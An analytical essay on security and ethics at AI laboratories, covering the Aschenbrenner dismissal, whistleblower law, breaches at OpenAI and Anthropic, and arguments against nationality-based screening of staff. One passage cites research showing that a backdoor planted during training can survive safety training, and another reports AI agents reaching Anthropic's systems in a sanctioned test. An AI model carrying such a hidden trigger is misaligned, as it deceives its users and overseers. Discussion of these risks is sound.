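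In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had belonged to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In early coverage, The Decoder and other outlets could not say what either researcher was alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, which NDTV quoted. He said he had written a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The leak, he said, consisted of sharing this document with three outside researchers for feedback.

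According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said that he had removed sensitive material first and that sharing such documents was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI reportedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timetable, its goal of solving alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) within four years.

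A public goal for safety research isn't quite the same as an internal planning date for AGI, so OpenAI could reasonably have considered the line confidential. But a rival would have learned very little from it, so the leak was minor if this was the most sensitive thing in the document.

Aschenbrenner believes he was really fired over a different document, an earlier memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key methods. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members and received a formal warning from human resources. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* reports his claim that human resources called the memo, which warned about theft by the Chinese Communist Party, "racist" and "unconstructive". He also says that a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and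 that managers later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned.

OpenAI didn't answer Transformer's request for comment. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, later told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner admits he shared the document, but the accounts conflict on why OpenAI dismissed him. An employer can punish a real breach of confidentiality and still act unfairly, if it would have overlooked the same breach by someone who hadn't annoyed management. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar documents to outsiders. If it usually did nothing, Aschenbrenner's explanation becomes much more likely. Izmailov's dismissal can't serve as a comparison, because the public doesn't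 know what he allegedly leaked.

The alleged remark about racism is even harder to judge, because it comes from one side of a private conversation. The memo's exact wording would also matter, since advice to watch colleagues of Chinese descent would be a claim about an ethnic group, while a warning that a particular government steals secrets is not.

### When disclosure is justified

Aschenbrenner's memo stayed inside the company. It is harder to judge when an insider is morally justified in taking confidential information outside it. The argument from public risk is that employees often learn of a danger before anyone else does. If a laboratory has found that its model can help people make a biological weapon and has hidden the result, the public would bear the consequences without having agreed to the secrecy. A promise of confidentiality to an employer is a weak reason to let strangers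 come to serious harm.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for this kind of disclosure that business ethics textbooks still use. He thought employees are permitted to go public if a product or policy threatens serious harm, they have told their immediate superior, and they have then tried every internal channel, up to the board if necessary. He thought they have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will work.

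De George's conditions need some changes to fit AI laboratories. An employee who expects a dangerous release tomorrow can't spend a month working through internal channels. Employees should also need good evidence before they are permitted to disclose, not just before they are obliged to, because mistakes about a model can be impossible to reverse. They should reveal no more than is needed, to the smallest audience able to act. A regulator can investigate a concealed test result without seeing the training method, and neither the regulator nor a newspaper needs the weights.

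The case for confidentiality is that employees may be wrong and can't take a disclosure back. An engineer on one team may not know that another team has already fixed the flaw. The risk of a mistaken leak also grows with the number of people who know the secret. Suppose 100 employees know something that ought to stay secret, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should come out. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A company that expects leaks will stop putting frank assessments of danger in writing, which makes everyone less safe.

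This objection applies strongly to publishing technical details, but only weakly to a confidential report to an official, who can check the claim before anything irreversible happens. It doesn't apply to general criticism that contains no secrets, yet laboratories have tried to restrict that too. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage reproduced by Willison, described an OpenAI exit agreement that forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned.

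Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If none exists, they argued, employees should be free to go to the public. This seems right for warnings, but too generous if it covers whole documents the employee hasn't read.

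Speaking out can still be expensive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, gave up his equity to do so, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw his posts warning about AI.

### Whistleblower protection for AI workers

No single federal law protects all American whistleblowers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws for private employees usually cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An engineer who warns officials that a model is likely to break out of its test environment may have no protection, because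 building such a model isn't necessarily illegal.

The immunity in trade-secret law has the same gap, since it doesn't clearly help someone reporting a danger that no law forbids.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and also cover contractors. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They write as advocates who support the bills and want further changes, but their description of the gap in the law is hard to dispute.

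California has gone further with its AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. However, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

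The law also protects fewer employees than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The special protection goes to employees whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, so a chip engineer who saw a concealed test result would probably not get it. An older California statute may still protect that engineer, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers to depart from their published safety plans or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

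SB 53 came too late to apply to Aschenbrenner, but his case is a useful test of what it protects. The law is meant to encourage internal warnings like his memo to the board, and it would protect the memo if his job qualified and the danger was great enough. It would not protect the document he sent to three outside researchers, because they were neither officials nor managers. It also does not protect a leak to a newspaper, however serious the danger.

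### How much security the law expects

Companies must take reasonable measures to protect their trade secrets, but courts don't require perfect security. Photographers had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to take pictures of its layout, and in 1970 a federal appeals court held that DuPont didn't have to put a roof over the site to keep its rights. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", because precautions cost money and make it harder for employees to work.

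His reasoning suits AI research. A laboratory could stop most leaks of training methods by forbidding teams to talk to each other, but it would then discover fewer methods. A laboratory that lets hundreds of employees copy the weights file itself has much less of an excuse, because few employees need to.

The legal requirement to take reasonable precautions is also a low standard for judging blame. It determines whether an owner can claim a trade secret, and ordinary contracts, passwords and badges do much to meet it. If a stolen model could help whoever obtains it attack hospitals, the laboratory owes the public more care than trade secret law requires.

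### What Google and OpenAI missed or kept quiet

Google failed to notice almost a year of copying by Linwei Ding. His theft convictions imply that jurors found the company's measures reasonable for at least some of the documents, but it relied on labels that were easy to remove, which was an obvious weakness. An alert based on volume could have caught him without labels, since few employees have a good reason to send more than a hundred files to a personal account in a day.

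Google was also too trusting when it did notice. An investigator accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted everything, and the company didn't cut off his access for another three weeks. This looks worse in hindsight than it was, since most employees who upload work files to a private account are probably just careless. But a company can check whether files have been deleted, at least on its own devices and with the employee's cooperation, and the chip designs were valuable enough to justify the effort.

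OpenAI's failure in 2023 was to keep a theft from the public and the FBI. Early that year, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but they didn't tell the public because the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so posed no threat to national security.

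OpenAI's reason for not telling the public is defensible, since American rules on reporting breaches mostly concern personal data and publicity could have attracted more hackers. Its reason for not telling the FBI is much weaker. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, and a private hacker can sell what he finds to a government the next day. OpenAI also relied on its own attribution of the attack. That attribution may well have been right, but telling the FBI was the best way to check it, because the FBI could have compared the intrusion with others that OpenAI knew nothing about.

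Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with this breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, a different incident must have prompted Aschenbrenner to send his memo, and OpenAI has not publicly described it.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded the company a few months earlier. The intrusion was a test under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. They reached salary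 details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. It said the agents had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access the same day. Anthropic also informed federal officials, 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). This was easier than it would have been for OpenAI in 2023, because the intruder had already identified itself.

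The 12-hour figure depends on when the counting starts, because Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral sells AI security tools and that investors value it at $1.4 billion. Cathedral therefore profits from an alarming story. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

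Anthropic has an interest in making the problem sound small. The absence of weights and code is only partly reassuring, because the OpenAI hacker found technical details in employees' discussions. Without reading Anthropic's messages, outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral's agents saw anything equally useful.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the *Washington Post*'s request. He considered the findings significant and said that outside software is a difficult problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. This is a fair assessment of Anthropic's blame, since it had defended its own software well but then connected it to products it had not checked carefully enough. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the test, because forbidding outsiders to look for flaws reduces bad publicity without fixing the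 flaws.

In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A release of the tool included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said no customer data was involved. The code contained 44 switches for unreleased features and references to unannounced models, and people copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to the blog of Digital Applied, a consultancy. The consultancy warned that attackers could study the code to design traps for the tool.

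Whoever made the packaging mistake did not intend to leak anything and bears little blame, unless they skipped a check they knew they had to make. Anthropic bears more, because one person's slip should not be enough to publish a company's source code. An automatic check of each release for files that don't belong in it would have taken little effort.

### Whether poor security lessens the thief's blame

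An engineer who steals files from an unprotected folder is still a thief, just as a burglar who finds a door unlocked is still a burglar. The laboratory owes its duty of care to investors, customers and the public, not to the thief, so the thief can't use its carelessness as an excuse. Poor security normally adds to the laboratory's blame without reducing the thief's.

Poor security makes the taker less to blame only when it affects what the taker knew. Suppose a laboratory keeps its chip designs in a folder open to every employee, marks none of them confidential and often lets people take documents home. A new engineer who copies the folder to study at the weekend may honestly believe that this is allowed. The engineer is less to blame because the laboratory's habits caused the mistake. Ding could not claim to have made this mistake, since he had told a business partner that the documents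 were confidential, and neither could Levandowski, who admitted that he knew the rules.

Strong security can also show how determined a thief was. Someone who disables an alarm and forges a colleague's approval has had several chances to reconsider, and the effort is good evidence of intent. An insider who only had to drag a file into another window may have been just as determined, but there is less evidence of it.

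American law sometimes treats a person who steals from a careless laboratory more gently than these arguments justify. If the laboratory's poor security defeats a charge of trade-secret theft, prosecutors might not be able to fall back on the main federal hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this law doesn't cover people who misuse information they were entitled to open. The laboratory could still sue for breach of contract. This outcome makes sense as a way to encourage companies to protect what they value, but it isn't a judgment of the thief's conduct.

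| Case | Recipient | What was taken or exposed | Strongest finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, 2016 | Himself and Uber | Thousands of self-driving-car files | Guilty plea covering one document | 18 months' prison, then a pardon; Uber settled with Waymo |
| xAI v. Li, 2025 | OpenAI, allegedly | Files about Grok, allegedly | None on the facts by June 2026 | No verdict by June 2026; Li denies wrongdoing |
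| xAI v. OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, allegedly | Source code and other secrets, allegedly | xAI did not plausibly allege knowing receipt or use | Dismissed for good in June 2026 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | The public | Model weights | Leak certain, leaker unknown | Copies spread; Meta later released Llama 2 openly |
| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | The public | Weights of an old model | Mistral blamed a customer's employee | Mistral did not demand removal |
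| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Three outside researchers | A document on safety planning | He admits sharing it but denies that it was sensitive | Dismissed; the reason is disputed |
| OpenAI breach, 2023 | Unknown hacker | Technical details from an internal forum | OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual | Not reported to the FBI |
| Anthropic intrusion, 2026 | Cathedral | Salary details, transcripts and internal messages | Anthropic confirmed limited access | Access closed; severity disputed |
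| Claude Code, 2026 | The public | Source code | Anthropic blamed human error | Copies spread within hours |

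## Whether nationality is evidence of risk

A laboratory that wants to guard its secrets better has to decide whom to check. Some officials, investors and campaigners think it should start with its foreign employees, and Chinese ones above all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some governments are trying to get AI secrets out of American laboratories.
2. Those governments can put pressure on their own nationals.
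3. Those nationals therefore pose a higher average risk than other employees.
4. Laboratories should therefore treat them differently.

Hardly anyone disputes that governments want AI laboratories' secrets. The conclusion that laboratories should treat people differently by nationality is much less certain, because it depends on how much higher the risk is, what the treatment consists of and what else a laboratory could do.

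### Who wants the secrets, and whom they can pressure

China's interest in AI technology is public. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that China lacked key AI technologies and had to "face up to the gap", as Chhabra recounted to senators. Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but Xi's words don't depend on Anthropic's interpretation. They show a motive for espionage, though a government can also close a gap by funding research. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

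China isn't the only government with a motive to spy. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged an alleged Russian agent with stalking employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company because it had helped Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Feds arrest alleged Russian agent they say stalked employees of Silicon Valley* (2026). Friendly countries spy too, and Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged that it had spied on American companies. A laboratory that took extra care with the nationals of every government interested in its work would have to include a great many nationalities.

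Some governments do pressure people living abroad. The best-known example is Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force people to return to China. *Chinese espionage in the United States*, an encyclopedia article, quotes an account of a target who received a message telling them to choose between returning and suicide. Chinese authorities have also arrested targets' relatives in China to gain leverage. The campaign's purpose was to make people return, not to obtain trade secrets, but officials who can jail someone's relatives could use the same threat to demand secrets.

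Fox Hunt also shows why nationality is a poor guide to who is under pressure. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the targets included Tibetans, Uyghurs and followers of the Falun Gong religious movement. These people have strong reason to hate the Chinese government, and some had presumably become citizens of other countries. Officials' power over an engineer comes mostly from having a relative, a house or a business of theirs within reach. A Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver may be harder to threaten than an American citizen whose parents live in Chengdu.

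### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

Advocates of extra scrutiny often say that Chinese nationals have a legal duty to spy, citing Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. In a common translation, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and "shall protect national intelligence work secrets they are aware of". The article also commits the state to protecting those who help.

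Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist intelligence work under Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law extends. The text doesn't limit the duty to people in China, and Article 10 lets intelligence agencies work at home and abroad. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law creates active duties to help, whereas earlier security laws were more defensive. On this reading, an officer could cite Article 7 when asking a Chinese engineer in San Francisco for a training method.

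The telecoms company Huawei took the opposite view when American regulators cited the law against it. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm it hired, gave the opinion that the law didn't apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and didn't authorise officials to order secret access to equipment. Lawyers who favour a narrow reading also stress the words "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect people's rights. The law penalises obstructing intelligence work and leaking its secrets, but none of its penalties plainly covers an engineer who declines to help.

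Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Zhong Lun in 2019 that such readings miss the point, because the party doesn't need a statute to make demands and no Chinese court would stop it. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation, also thinks Article 7 matters less than foreigners suppose. Clarke's reply seems right, but it weakens the argument from the law as well as Huawei's defence. If officials could apply the same pressure without Article 7, the article is almost no evidence of which engineers they will press or which will give in.

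The duty to assist Chinese intelligence, under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, is also a poor guide to who is vulnerable to pressure. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and under its nationality law a citizen who settles abroad and takes another citizenship automatically loses Chinese nationality. An engineer who becomes an American is then outside Article 7, but the engineer's parents in China are as exposed to pressure from the state as before.

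### What a higher average risk amounts to

Some foreign governments probably find compatriots easier to recruit, because their officials share a language with them, meet them at alumni events and can find their relatives. So the average risk may well be higher for nationals of some countries. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much higher, so the numbers in the following example are invented, and chosen to favour extra scrutiny.

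In a hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 employees, 1,000 are nationals of country X. Four employees are spies, and three of them are from X. The rate is 3 in 1,000 among X's nationals and 1 in 3,000 among everyone else. An employee from X is therefore nine times as likely to be a spy, but 997 of the 1,000 employees from X are innocent.

The laboratory has a security check that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. If it checks only the 1,000 employees from X, it can expect to catch 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 spies and to flag 0.05 × 997, or about 50, innocent people. Roughly 19 in 20 of the 53 or so flagged employees are therefore innocent. The check is still useful because it narrows 1,000 people to about 53 to look at more closely, but it does great harm if managers treat a flag as proof of guilt and start suspending people.

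A check used only on nationals of X cannot catch the fourth spy. It also produces misleading statistics, because every spy the laboratory catches will come from X and the policy will look like a complete success. It would look just as successful if there were 30 spies among the other 3,000 employees, since nobody is checking them. Real figures on who gets caught are misleading in the same way wherever investigators have concentrated on one group.

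Checking the other 3,000 employees as well would catch 0.9 more spies on average and flag another 150 innocent people. That is about 167 false alarms for each extra spy, compared with about 18 in the group from X. If false alarms do a lot of harm and the ninefold difference is real, this is a fair argument for screening by nationality.

### Average risk and evidence against a person

Suppose that one of the four spies, chosen at random, now leaks a file. The chance that the leaker comes from X is 75 per cent, but 1,000 employees come from X, so the chance that any given one of them leaked the file is 0.075 per cent, or about 1 in 1,333. That is nine times the chance for any other employee, which is about 1 in 12,000. A manager who hears the 75 per cent figure may begin to see the employees from X as suspects, but both individual chances are so small that it would be absurd to accuse anyone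 on that basis.

Computer logs would change these numbers much more. Suppose they show that the leaker must be one of 20 people who opened the file that week, eight from X and twelve from elsewhere. If nothing else distinguishes them, each of the eight now has about an 11 per cent chance of being the leaker, and each of the twelve about 1 per cent. Each of the 20 is now more than 140 times as likely to be the leaker as before.

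Nationality still makes a difference within the 20. There is about an 86 per cent chance that the leaker is one of the eight, but this result depends entirely on the invented ninefold rate. If the true ratio were two to one, each of the eight would have a chance of about 7 per cent and each of the twelve about 4 per cent, and an investigator who concentrated on the eight would miss the leaker more than four times in ten. The sensible course is to examine all 20, which takes little effort.

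Philosophers of law have tried to explain why it is wrong to convict someone on a group's statistics, even when the statistics make guilt likely. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a person should be causally connected to what that person did. The record of a midnight transfer of the file to a private account has that connection because the theft produced it, but the engineer's passport does not. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), which is whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. If the engineer had stolen nothing, the record of the transfer probably wouldn't exist, but the engineer would still come from X.

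Both tests allow nationality as background to other evidence, for example to explain how an engineer met officials from the ministry that received the files.

### Screening as prevention

The strongest reply to all this is that a laboratory can decide whom to check without the proof a jury would need to convict, just as airport staff can search a suitcase without proving that its owner is a terrorist. If a stolen file could help a hostile army, a risk of 3 in 1,000 may be worth acting on, and a laboratory that waits for evidence against a particular person will act only after the file has gone.

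American security clearances separate risk from culpability, at least on paper. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and an applicant can lose a clearance because of relatives abroad without having done anything wrong. Under the presidential order governing clearances for contractors' employees, a refusal is not a judgement of the applicant's loyalty. Officials also examine each applicant's relatives, property and contacts, and let the applicant explain them, which makes the assessment more precise than a rule based on nationality.

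The reply holds for light measures but not for heavy ones. Asking an employee a few extra questions takes little time and can be worth doing at a risk of 3 in 1,000. If the invented laboratory refused to employ anyone from X, it would exclude 997 innocent people to keep out three spies, and the fourth spy would still work there. Even that assumes X's government would not respond, when it would probably start paying people from other countries to spy instead.

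Group screening is unfair partly because it puts the whole burden on people who can't do anything to escape it, whereas searching every suitcase inconveniences everyone a little. The burden can also spread beyond the targeted group. Nationality isn't visible, so a manager who hears that nationals of X are a risk will probably go by names and faces, and come to suspect citizens whose grandparents came from X.

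Suspicion based on nationality can also make security worse. If police in an engineer's home country visit the engineer's parents, the laboratory's security staff need to know. But if the laboratory already treats everyone from that country as a possible traitor, the engineer may fear being fired for reporting the visit.

A laboratory that excluded people by nationality could lose a very large amount of talent. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups and that most people with AI doctorates in the United States are foreign-born. The institute campaigns for more skilled immigration, but there is similar evidence from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees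 in China, slightly more than in the United States. A first degree from China doesn't establish Chinese citizenship, and some of these researchers will have since become Americans. Still, a laboratory that avoided Chinese nationals would turn away a good part of its field.

Chhabra, a critic of the Chinese government, told senators that the United States "benefits enormously" from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals, and that China's large domestic supply of talent makes it less vulnerable when people stop moving between countries. Researchers whom American laboratories reject wouldn't stop working, and some might take jobs with Chinese ones. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. After five years under restrictions, he left for China, where he led the country's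 missile programme.

In the few jobs with access to the weights of a laboratory's best model, one spy may do more harm than a hundred good researchers do good. A security officer could make the same claim about the whole staff, but that is very hard to believe.

Governments also recruit people who aren't their nationals. Ahmad Abouammo, who acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia at Twitter, was an American citizen. Robert Maegerle, a retired DuPont engineer who helped Walter Liew obtain the company's pigment process for Chinese buyers, was also American. Citizenship and a clearance don't remove the risk either. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which employs only US citizens. ARLnow's *Recent FBI arrest in Arlington follows long line of local espionage cases* (2025) describes how he allegedly copied out classified information and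 arranged to give it to an FBI agent he took for a foreign official. By that account he volunteered, so screening for foreign pressure would not have identified him.

These cases show that a laboratory whose only check was for X's nationals would have a serious gap. They are too few to show that the average risk is equal across nationalities.

### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's staff

In a March 2026 declaration in federal court, Emil Michael, the Defense Department under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, argued that the company's foreign staff, including Chinese nationals, added to the security risk. Anthropic had sued after the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated it a "supply chain risk." The department made that designation after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans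 or for lethal autonomous warfare.

Any insider who helps train a model, at any laboratory, might hide a backdoor in it, meaning a secret trigger that changes how the model behaves. The worry is reasonable. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger might never find it. Anthropic's competitors also recruit all over the world, so the same worry applies to them.

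The department's own behaviour also counts against the argument. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that a Pentagon agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and that the department had identified no supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026. On that day Michael signed a four-page memo, which the court treated as the government's entire rationale. The memo's conclusion, as the order quotes it, lists complaints about Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged wish to approve operations, its hostility in the press and its questions about one military operation. None of these complaints is about anyone's nationality. American courts normally judge an official decision by the reasons officials gave when they made it, so a point made in a declaration two weeks later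 carries little weight.

Anthropic answered that the department had found no real danger. It produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the department and cloud companies test each new model before use. This evidence deals well with the fear of remote sabotage but less well with the fear of a backdoor planted during training. In a parallel case before the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also argues that the department failed to consider milder measures, such as operational controls. If foreign staff had been the real concern, an obvious milder measure would have been to ask who worked on the military's models and restrict access to those models.

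Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the designation violated the governing statute. She wrote that the government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any comparable model, which left "only one factor unique to Anthropic", trust. By that account, the company's foreign employees did not set it apart from other suppliers. The case concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so it did not settle whether a laboratory may screen its own staff by nationality, or whether doing so would be wise.

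### Calls to hire citizens after the OpenAI arrest

The debate moved from the government to employers in October 2026, after the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who was accused of bugging OpenAI and was about to fly home on a one-way ticket (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, called on AI companies to hire American citizens. Katrina Mulligan, a former national security official who works at OpenAI, argued against this. At the end of the month, advocacy groups warned that foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google were a threat to national security, and complained of a lack of federal oversight (Casiano, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates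 warn*, 2026).

If the danger is that a hostile government could pressure a researcher, citizenship is a poor measure of risk. A citizens-only rule would have kept the accused engineer out of OpenAI, but it would also have excluded every British, Canadian and Indian researcher there, although nobody had accused their governments of anything in this case. It would still admit a naturalised citizen who could be pressured through parents living within reach of a hostile police force.

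Hiring only citizens may be less practical for AI laboratories than it looks from Luckey's own industry. Arms-export rules already limit much defence work to citizens, permanent residents and a few others, so weapons companies have built their workforces around that limit, whereas AI laboratories have long hired from international doctoral programmes. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, argues that foreign-born researchers power America's lead in AI and that the Trump administration has not made recruiting them a priority. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, largely sidestepped the subject when asked about it at an event on winning the AI race. A laboratory that switched to hiring only citizens would need years to replace the people it lost, and competitors abroad would try to recruit them.

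A more modest version of the proposal would require security clearances only for a few posts, such as those with direct access to the weights. There is a stronger case for this version because it matches the restriction to the damage a person could do, and because clearance investigators look at debts, lies and foreign contacts as well as citizenship. It would still exclude some of the best candidates for those posts, and it wouldn't have stopped someone like Laatsch.

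### What US employment law allows

American law treats national origin and citizenship differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, which includes the country a person's ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens isn't in itself national-origin discrimination. But such a rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by origin. A laboratory that hired British citizens and turned away Chinese citizens would struggle to show that origin played no part.

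The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids most employers to favor citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents when they recruit, hire or fire. It doesn't give the same protection to people on temporary work visas, so a laboratory can often decline to sponsor visas. A citizens-only rule is generally illegal unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Most of what Luckey and Maguire proposed would therefore need a change in the law or a government order, at least for jobs outside classified work.

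Section 1981 of Title 42, an older civil-rights statute, guarantees everyone an equal right to make contracts. The Supreme Court has applied it to discrimination based on ancestry, and several lower courts have applied it to discrimination against non-citizens. An employee whom a laboratory singled out for extra monitoring might sue under section 1981 or Title VII, since both cover treatment at work as well as hiring.

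Title VII has a national security exception that lets an employer reject a person who can't meet a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. Export controls do depend on nationality. Showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt.

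An export rule that requires a licence for one chip design doesn't entitle a laboratory to keep a whole nationality out of its offices, but employers can misapply such rules. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had used export rules as a reason to reject refugees and people with asylum, whom those rules treat like citizens. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

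### Access, conduct, undisclosed ties and ownership

A laboratory can look for spies without considering where anyone was born. The simplest alternative is to check people according to what they could take. Suppose that in the invented laboratory 400 employees can copy the weights or the main training methods, and that two of the four spies are among them. That is more than chance would produce, but spies and their handlers look for access, and a government gains little from a source in the canteen. The same check would then give these expected results:

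| Employees checked | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | False alarms per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 from X | 2.7 | 50 | 18 |
| All 4,000 | 3.6 | 200 | 56 |
| The 400 with the most access | 1.8 | 20 | 11 |

Checking by access catches fewer spies here than checking by nationality, but it produces fewer false alarms per spy caught and concentrates on the people who could do the most harm. It can also catch spies of any nationality. The result depends on how many of the spies are assumed to have high access. If only one did, the check would catch an average of 0.9 spies, with about 22 false alarms per spy caught, a slightly worse ratio than checking by nationality. A laboratory can improve its odds by cutting the number of people with high access from 400 to 50 and by requiring two people to approve any copy.

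Checking only the high-access employees who are from X would be worse than checking everyone with high access. If a quarter of the 400 high-access employees are from X, the narrower check would avoid about 15 false alarms, but the laboratory would not examine 300 people who have access to its most valuable files.

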